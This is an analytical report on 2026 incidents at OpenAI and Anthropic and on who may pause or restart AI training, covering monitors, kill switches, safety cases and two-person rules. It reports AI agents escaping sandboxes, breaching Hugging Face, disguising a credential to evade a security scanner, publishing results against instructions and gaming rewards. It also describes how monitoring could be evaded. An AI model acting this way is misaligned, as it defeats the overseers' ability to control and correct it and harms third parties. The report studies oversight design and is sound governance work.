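The alert of 19 July arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if the people paged did not respond "within a short period of time". It did not say how short, and it mentioned only evaluations, so a training run might continue until someone responded.

By November, OpenAI's monitoring system could stop a job on its own, depending on the details and severity of what it found, according to The Indian Express. The timer promised in August would act when people failed to respond, even if the monitor's findings were not severe enough for it to stop the job itself. None of the reports on Control Room establishes that the timer is in use.

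Automatic stops are easier to justify when they can be undone. If the engine only refuses requests, a false alarm wastes some computing time and perhaps spoils a test. But shutting down the whole evaluation and deleting its containers destroys volatile evidence when nobody is there to save it. OpenAI's wording allows for either. OpenAI refers to stopping or pausing jobs, but Raj reports that Control Room records a stopped job as "terminated", and it is unclear whether such a job can later continue under the same identifier.

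A 30-minute limit could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. But responders had to work out which job was responsible before they could stop it, which is easier if every request carries an identifier. It is also unclear whether the limit would have applied, because the alert came from a general cybersecurity tool. OpenAI announced the limit for alerts from its misalignment monitors and has not said whether it also covers the older security tools.

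### The promised decision rights

In August, OpenAI also promised to make clearer who has the authority to impose containment and notify affected parties, and to specify which teams must take part in the response.

OpenAI does not appear to have published this allocation since. The first twenty titles in OpenAI's index of safety research go back to about the release of Astra in September. None is about decision rights, though one is for a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment. This is weak evidence, because the allocation could be in a longer post, or OpenAI could have adopted it internally.

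The nearest public statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (published 18 November 2026), covers approval to proceed. According to the document, a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews take place before a model moves to the next stage and do not settle who can stop a run overnight.

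For severe alerts, the August rule comes close to giving the responders that power, since they can end the experiment. It is unclear whether one responder may do so alone or whether a research manager could overrule them. OpenAI "expects" a pause but has not said what happens if staff miss the deadline.

It is even less clear who can authorize a restart. A 30-minute rule would not have prevented the restart of 7 July, because staff had already interrupted the evaluations and had no rule for resuming them. OpenAI could create such a rule by withdrawing its approval of a job's safety case whenever a serious alert proved true, so that no one could restart the job under the old case. It has not announced one.

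### Whether the monitors would have given a day's warning

In October, OpenAI gave more detail about its claim that the new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It had replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors on. According to Business Today, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

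According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached the public internet through the rebuilt package store at 00:06 on 8 July, and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. If the monitors had reacted to that first connection, they would have given three days' warning. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have come at 22:38 on 9 July, so the replay probably counts from when agents took control of the machine around their sandbox that day.

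On this reading, a pause half an hour after the page would have come more than ten hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials used in the attack. That would have given staff a good chance to prevent the breach, provided they also stopped the other agents. But it would have been too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal, on whose machine agents had been running code since 08:30 that morning. The claim of a day's warning applies only to Hugging Face. It also leaves open whether the monitors would have reacted to the message board or the first internet connection, both of which came earlier.

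The replay has the benefit of hindsight, and it tests only whether an alert would have gone out. OpenAI's staff received warnings in May and June and let the work continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had acted on it. The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught a real escape during training and a person started work on it within minutes. But a single success gives little indication of how many incidents the monitors miss.

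Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research carried out inside the company. The test covered the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, not the later changes. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of Control Room either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent measurements of Control Room's performance, and no figures for how often staff have used it or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

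The false alerts matter most for judging the 30-minute rule. Staff who receive one severe alert a month can investigate it carefully and pause when in doubt, but staff who receive twenty a night will either pause a lot of work or start clearing alerts by habit. OpenAI could show which is happening by publishing the number of severe alerts, the share that staff cleared within 30 minutes, and how many of those turned out to be real.

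## Who paused and restarted training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The 30-minute rule and Control Room apply to individual jobs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped whole categories of work, sometimes for weeks. Both companies have explained what led to these pauses and what they changed before restarting. Neither has said who ordered any of the pauses in the table or who approved a restart.

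| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What the company did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some weeks before 20 July | A model built for long tasks got around restrictions | Staff use of that model | Turned the incidents into tests, retrained the model, added monitoring |
| OpenAI, from late July | The attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Built a safer way to run code, then reviewed each job |
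| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Strengthened and tested research environments, extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ran smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Had agents attack its defences, fixed what they found, barred internet access |
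| Anthropic, summer | Claude models acted without permission on real systems | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Added automatic blocking and set rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | The same | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Added a blocking system for training; some environments were still paused on 31 August |

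### The model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's first known pause of the year involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. OpenAI's blog post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong. Staff had asked the model to work on a public contest for training a small language model quickly and to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, so withdrawing the model could not undo the disclosure. Several later record entries credit the method.

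In another incident, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past and wrote openly that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither kind of behaviour.

OpenAI used the recorded failures to write new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. On that basis, it restored limited access.

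This is the clearest case in which restarting depended on preserved evidence. OpenAI could not have run the check without the transcripts and enough of the original environment to recreate it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a replay may not repeat the original behaviour, so a single good result could be luck. It has not disclosed how many cases it used or how many times it ran them.

The severity ratings are also open to question. One action the safeguards missed was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine, but it timed out before doing anything. On a machine holding evidence of an incident, the same command would have wiped the memory of those processes, so a lab that wants to keep volatile evidence should rate it as more than a minor nuisance.

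By the time the blog post appeared, the restored model had been back in use for several weeks. OpenAI therefore knew before the July attack that a persistent model would look for ways out of its sandbox, and it had built a monitor for such attempts. But it did not extend the conditions for restoring that model to others like it, and it ran another persistent model in the July cyber evaluations without the monitors it already used on other work.

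### OpenAI's pauses in late July and August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Reviewing each job takes longer than restarting them all at once, but a mistake puts only one job at risk instead of the whole research environment.

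On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", without giving start or end dates. That description excludes models OpenAI never planned to release, including the one that led the attack. The exclusion may have made little practical difference, since OpenAI had already locked that model away and was reviewing other research jobs. But many news reports used the phrase "paused training", which suggests a much broader pause than the one OpenAI disclosed.

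Astra was the other reason for slowing down. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI then required its strictest security for Astra jobs. Many of them were still paused on 18 August, waiting to move to safer environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The article does not suggest that the government had to approve the delay or its end.

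OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it wanted to use smaller runs to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Smaller runs are a sensible first step, though they may miss behaviour that appears only later in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised sharing rose during its research model's training, and a small run that ended before the rise would have looked safe. OpenAI did not say in August how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders have no standard for judging the restart ten days later.

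### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused training again after its monitors caught the September escape, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, which may be a slip for the 20th. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September.

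This pause was broader than the one in August, covering evaluation as well as training. Staff must also have lost at least some use of the models, because OpenAI resumed internal inference on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart.

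Agents had done all of these things in July. OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening and testing the same research environments, and had restarted training based on that work. Either the August tests were not thorough enough or the agents available in September were better at finding flaws. Both explanations are plausible, and both suggest that a lab that passes a security test should train for only a limited time before testing again.

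OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut jobs down. It also barred the models in training from the internet. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether an agent could find a harder route.

A lab in this position has to decide when it has tested enough. One possible rule is to wait for several days without a serious new finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have been finding one serious flaw every two days on average. At that rate, they would find none in five days about 8 per cent of the time by chance, and none in one day about 61 per cent of the time. Five clean days would therefore be fair evidence that the rate had fallen, but one clean day would mean very little. OpenAI has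 not disclosed whether its testers were still finding flaws when it restarted.

No one outside OpenAI took part in the restart that the company has made public. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that, the day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. Their test covered the monitoring as it stood in July, so it could not have confirmed that the October version was safe.

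The pause had one benefit outside the company. OpenAI's agents found that an error in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them.

### What Anthropic stopped

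Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a temporary pause in some advanced training over rogue agents. Its models had gained access to real systems in two sets of incidents. The three break-ins it reported on 30 July happened during tests in which someone had left internet access on by mistake. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's pause followed from OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which had prompted Anthropic to look through its own records in July.

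According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic does not say when either pause began. Meanwhile, it built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's August rule, the classifier stops the agent before people investigate, but Anthropic does not mention saving the state of the agent's machine before the task ends.

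Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, which was possible only because it had kept the transcripts. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside them.

Outside testers had to accept new practices before they could resume. By default, their tests must now run in a sandbox with no internet access, and they must verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. This last check would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents stuck on unsolved tasks posted most of the messages on the message board. Anthropic also wants testers to write limits as instructions.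 In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

Anthropic designed a different version of the classifier for use in training, because penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it can teach it to avoid being caught. Like OpenAI in late July, Anthropic restarted training in stages. Higher-risk training environments stayed paused for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for an updated classifier.

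In February, before these incidents became known, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. It had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, changed the training environments and resumed training.

In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, though it did not stop training altogether. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and had to repair each one and have it recertified before using it in another training run.

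Even with these checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in training. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on the same kind of judgment, and Anthropic's experience suggests that staff at any lab will sometimes clear an alert they should have acted on.

Anthropic names the initiator of only one large interruption, which also dates from April. Its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research and other work where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort missed evaluations,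 especially those run by outside firms, where the incidents reported in July took place. The criteria did not cover the weakness behind those incidents.

### Who may decide under the companies' own rules

The authority to pause training is most likely to be set out in the frameworks that leading AI companies have published for managing catastrophic risks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that leadership may also decide without the group's participation.

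The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High capability level, and during development as well for those at the Critical level. Under these rules, the finding about Astra on 6 August therefore called for the Safety Advisory Group to conduct a review and for leadership to decide whether development could continue. OpenAI does not mention the group or the board committee in its August account of the pauses, so it is unclear whether either played a part.

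The Hugging Face attack fits the framework less well. In the 2025 version, working autonomously for long periods and undermining safeguards are only "research categories", which OpenAI studies without attaching the same conditions to them. Escaping from a sandbox does not by itself put a model at the Critical level. OpenAI seems to have recognised the gap, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk procedures to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around oversight, but it does not clearly cover models still in training.

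Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training of more capable models if it could not provide the required protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The February 2026 revision removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's published explanation was mainly concerned with what happens if one developer stops to add protections while others continue.

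Anthropic's summer pauses therefore took place after it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The company's account of the pauses does not mention either officer, and it is unclear who ordered them under the current policy. Anthropic evidently could still pause under the revised policy, but it is harder for outsiders to predict or insist on a pause that a company has not promised.

Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be involved, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Under its own framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risks "material and unjustifiable". This provision does not specify who would have to order a shutdown or when one would be mandatory.

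### How the frameworks scored on escalation

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. The score takes one of seven values from 0 to 100 per cent. It measures how fully the company's framework covers the criterion, not how likely the company is to handle an incident well.

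| Score | Meaning | Companies on escalation procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest standard | None |
| 90% | Comprehensive, including unusual cases | None |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps | NVIDIA |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Partly covered, with few details | OpenAI, Amazon, Magic |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Meta |
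| 0% | Not mentioned | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere |

NVIDIA ranked first largely because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for committing to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. The researchers found xAI's steps more detailed but marked them down because the company could choose whether to take each one.

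OpenAI's score of 25 per cent fits what happened in July, when it turned out to be unclear who held authority there, but one case cannot validate the scores. Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks, so the scores don't reflect private procedures or whether a company keeps its promises. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Most of them worked at SaferAI, and they disclose that this nonprofit had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. Scorers might also reasonably disagree over whether a procedure deserves 25 or 50 per cent, so large differences between scores are more informative than small ones.

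Escalation has little effect on the overall rankings. It makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that went from 0 to 100 per cent on escalation would gain only about 1.6 points overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest totals, at 34 and 33 per cent, but these are almost no guide to how well either company could stop a dangerous run.

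### Safety cases as a condition of restart

Someone could now argue for a restart at OpenAI in a written safety case. The Insider reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved one. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training appeared between early September and late October, judging by their place in its research index, so the company may not have had them in their present form when it restarted on 1 October.

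According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced models usually argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent such harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt it. These arguments differ a great deal in strength when applied to OpenAI's restarts.

OpenAI could not easily argue that Astra lacked dangerous abilities, because it had concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking skills. By October it had a stronger argument that its safeguards would work, since it had removed internet access and used agents to attack its defences. That argument was still incomplete, because the agents had found several ways through the defences and nobody outside OpenAI had checked the repairs. Evidence from July and September suggested that the models might try to escape. The smaller training runs in August were an attempt to get better evidence on this.

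The guidelines include incident investigations. OpenAI's reasons for restarting in October covered its tests, repairs, monitoring and shutdown systems, but not why a model in training had tried to get out. Eleven days may have been too short for a full root-cause investigation. A lab can reasonably resume before it understands the cause if it has good grounds to think that its safeguards will hold. In its safety case, the lab should then state that the cause is unknown, give more weight to the safeguards and set a date for finishing the investigation.

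A safety case would also make an unjustified restart easier to recognise. If OpenAI had written one for the evaluations it resumed on 7 July, it would have had to claim that agents could not reach the internet through the rebuilt package store. Agents reached the internet that way within a day. But a safety case can prevent a restart only if someone outside the team that wants to run the job can reject it, and OpenAI has not said who approves safety cases.

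### Commercial pressure and the evidence of costly pauses

A company that decides on its own pauses has reasons to keep them short. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings worth around a trillion dollars when they disclosed their pauses. OpenAI employees have described pressure from executives to finish tests quickly. Both companies' frameworks have allowed them to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. If companies base their standards on their rivals', one company with weak safeguards can lead the others to weaken theirs.

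However, both companies did stop work that was expensive to stop. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused its most capable models again a month later. Anthropic moved 150 engineers and halted most new product features. These actions are hard to explain if commercial pressure always prevails. Neither company has published its losses in money, computing time or delayed releases, so their size is uncertain.

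The timing weakens this evidence for OpenAI. Its pauses in late July and August followed a public attack on another company, when carrying on as normal might have driven away customers and invited regulation, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused. OpenAI's withdrawal of the long-horizon model and Anthropic's discarded training and April freeze are better evidence of restraint because they came before public attention. But withdrawing a model from a small group of staff and losing three days of training are both small sacrifices. Anthropic's month-long freeze, together with its security effort, is the strongest example of a company making a considerable sacrifice before an incident forced it to act.

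There is also no public list of the times a company considered a pause and decided against it. OpenAI's on-call staff considered one and decided against it on 27 June, and outsiders know this only because of what happened later. The published pauses show that both companies will stop valuable work after serious harm, and sometimes before it, but not how often either company stops when it has only a warning.

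Pressure probably affects the restart more than the decision to stop. Just after an incident, the danger is vivid and the pause has delayed little work. Two weeks later the delay has grown, nothing further has gone wrong, and staff who want to resume can point to a list of repairs. Anthropic argues that pacing the whole industry requires companies and government to coordinate in a way outsiders can verify, and it supports adopting such a mechanism as soon as possible. This would reduce the fear of losing ground during a pause, but it would not settle who inside a company may declare the pause over. OpenAI and Anthropic could each make that public now, without waiting for their rivals.

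## Stops by one person and decisions that need several

Other dangerous fields have long had rules on who may stop work and who must agree before it goes ahead. Two people must be present when anyone works on an American nuclear weapon, but a single operator can shut down a reactor, and a single controller can stop a rocket launch. The rules differ because the dangerous mistake is different in each case. AI labs could combine them by letting any one person pause a run but requiring several people from separate teams to restart it.

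### Two people for a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. This is a form of multi-person authorisation, in which nobody can take a particular action without at least one other person's agreement.

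A U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction on nuclear safety requires members of a two-person team to have training, certification of their personal reliability and a commander's authorisation. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling entry to a restricted zone cannot form one with somebody inside it. Staff must report a violation whenever someone was alone with an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if there is no sign that they did.

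Misuse is still possible with two people present, since both may miss an error or they may plan the misuse together. The stated aim of the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) was to ensure that a lone person "cannot" carry out a wrong act. The aim of the 2020 instruction that replaced it is only to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such acts.

Even under this rule, one person can stop the work. Each team member must take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop an incorrect procedure, and the instruction does not require the other member's consent.

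In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys set too far apart for one person to reach both in time, as President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes. The keys limit what a crew member can do alone, but Department of Defense policy still makes the president the "sole authority" for deciding to use the weapons. A lab's rule would have a similar gap if it required two engineers to approve a restart but let the chief executive order both to approve it.

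### One person to shut down a reactor or hold a rocket

The main danger with a reactor is delay, so a licensed operator who believes that a reactor is becoming unsafe can shut it down by hand without first getting a manager's agreement. A needless shutdown loses some electricity and makes work for the staff who restart the reactor, whereas a late one could damage the fuel. After a shutdown, the fuel still produces heat and staff have to keep cooling it, but the reactor is much safer.

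Similar rules exist in other workplaces. Any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line, and US regulations provide for stop-work authority on offshore oil installations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty older mechanisms for checking decisions, including these two, as models for controlling advanced AI.

Before a launch, mission control polls each station in turn, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the person who objects does not have to win an argument. Their source is the memoir of Gene Kranz, a former NASA flight director, so they are describing a practice rather than a written rule. The poll also involves multi-person authorisation, because the launch can go ahead only if every station agrees.

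All of these rules make it easy to reach the safer state and hard to leave it. A weapon is safest when nobody touches it, a reactor when it is shut down, and a rocket when it is on the ground. An AI run is usually safest when paused, but stopping a model that monitors other agents leaves them unmonitored. One person should therefore have the authority to pause a run reversibly, but not to pause its monitors.

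### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three people are watching a run. Each has a 0.9 chance of calling for a stop in a real emergency and a 0.02 chance of calling for one when nothing is wrong. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the three judge independently.

| Who must call for a stop | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 5.9% |
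| Any two | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| All three | 72.9% | Under 0.001% |

If any one person may stop the run, it continues through an emergency only if all three miss the emergency, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance of stopping the run in an emergency is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Requiring two of the three to agree, rather than one, cuts false stops by a factor of about 50 but raises missed emergencies from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent.

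The best rule depends on how common emergencies are and what each mistake costs. If the three review 1,000 alarms a year, 10 of them real, letting any one person stop a run would cause about 57 more false stops a year than requiring two, and would catch one extra emergency roughly every four years. The one-person rule is worthwhile only if a missed emergency costs more than about 210 times as much as a false stop. If a missed emergency costs $4 million and a short pause costs $2,000, the one-person rule is clearly better. If each pause costs $20,000, the two rules are about equal. The case for one-person stops therefore depends on keeping pauses short and cheap. These figures leave out the harm done while staff look for a second person, which makes the case somewhat stronger.

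With the same numbers, requiring agreement is safer for restarts. Suppose a run is still dangerous, and each of the three people has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving its restart. The chance that it is restarted is about 27 per cent if any one of them can restart it, but 0.1 per cent if all three must approve.

In practice, people who look at the same screen and answer to the same manager do not judge independently. If the three always reached the same conclusion, every rule in the table would stop 90 per cent of emergencies and cause a false stop 2 per cent of the time, so the extra people would add nothing.

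Suppose three people rely on the same monitor, which shows nothing in 5 per cent of emergencies, and each person still responds to 90 per cent of emergencies overall. If any one of them can stop the run, together they would catch about 95 per cent of emergencies, but they would miss about fifty times as many as they would if their failures were independent. A fourth person watching the same monitor would hardly help, but someone reading the network logs might.

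### Who should be able to do what

A lab could sort its actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether staff could undo it.

| Action | Who may take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run and save its state | Any one person on duty | Staff can reverse a mistaken pause |
| Kill a process or wipe a machine | Two people, or one if a pause has failed and harm continues | It destroys evidence |
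| Lift a pause after a false alarm | Two people from separate teams | A quick check keeps false alarms cheap |
| Restart after a confirmed incident | One person each from research, security and safety | An unsafe restart could repeat the harm |
| Release quarantined weights for a study | Several people from separate teams | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Delete logs or weights | Several people, including one from outside the team under investigation | Nobody can undo it |
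| Disable the stop system or its monitors | Several people from separate teams | It removes protection from every run |
| Change the list of approvers | The same group | Otherwise one person could appoint an accomplice |

Separate teams are useful because they may know different things. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026, one team had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders handling the break-in did not know about it. If several teams had needed to approve the restart, one of them might have mentioned the board, though the team that had seen it might not have been among them.

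The lab also has to be sure that each approval comes from a different person. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves in June, and a system that only counted accounts could count one agent with two accounts as two approvers. Each approver should therefore confirm with a physical security device, on a machine that no agent can reach.

Some emergencies justify an exception to rules that require two people. The U.S. Air Force lets people depart from its two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to staff or to a weapon's security, if they report it. The Department of Defense keeps certain limits even in an emergency, and nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A lab could similarly let one person kill a dangerous process, but never let one person release quarantined weights or turn off the stop system.

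### Two proposals for AI projects

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) divides authority in much the same way. The project is a hypothetical US government effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once. That person might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later. Before training resumed, the technical team would present a safety case to the board, which might need a supermajority to approve it.

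Senior employees would take turns being the one person who carries out halts. While on duty, this person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This is a sensible precaution, but every halt would then depend on one person answering. If an employee raises the alarm in 90 per cent of emergencies and the person on duty acts on 90 per cent of those alarms, only 81 per cent of emergencies lead to a halt. A lab with a central stop service like OpenAI's could avoid this by letting everyone on duty use it directly.

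Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give stop authority to an independent supervisor from outside, placed inside each lab. The supervisor could stop the lab from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. For systems that act too fast for people to respond, Rosenbacke and colleagues would require "two keys" before anyone lets them run.

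Neither proposal fully settles what happens if the approvers don't respond. Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for a pause of more than an hour, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent body extend a short emergency stop. Taken literally, either rule could let a run resume because nobody was available to extend the pause. Hastings-Woodhouse also requires a safety case before training resumes, but does not explain which rule would prevail if the two conflict. It would be safer to keep the run paused until the approvers reach a decision, and to give them a deadline for meeting.

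Both proposals rest on argument and analogy. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their fifty examples are not evidence that rules from other fields would work for AI. Three of that paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject.

### Needless and malicious stops

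With the invented figures above, one-person stops would produce about 58 false stops a year. If every restart required a meeting of three teams, each false stop would be disruptive, and the case for letting one person stop a run would weaken. The design therefore lets two people lift a pause after a false alarm.

An employee could also abuse the power to pause, for example by stopping a rival team's run every night. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which compliance or risk staff would quickly review, but warns that this may be too slow if a system can become dangerous within hours or minutes. A better remedy is to record who ordered each pause and let several people jointly suspend the authority of anyone who misuses it. An intruder with a stolen account could also waste computing time by pausing runs, but could not restart anything.

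A lab should not set a target for the number of stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that many stops may mean either that staff are vigilant or that earlier controls are weak. They would also count how many decisions changed after somebody objected, which they consider the most informative figure.

### Staff who are afraid to stop a run

Junior staff may not dare to use authority they formally have. In 1977, two airliners collided at Tenerife after a junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist. Flight crew training now teaches junior members to speak up. OpenAI employees have described pressure to finish tests quickly, which could also make someone on duty reluctant to interrupt one.

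Suppose fear lowers each person's chance of acting in an emergency from 0.9 to 0.5. If any one of three people can stop the run, they will stop it in 87.5 per cent of emergencies. If two of the three must agree, they will stop it in only half. The one-person rule is less affected by fear, but it helps little when only one frightened person is on duty.

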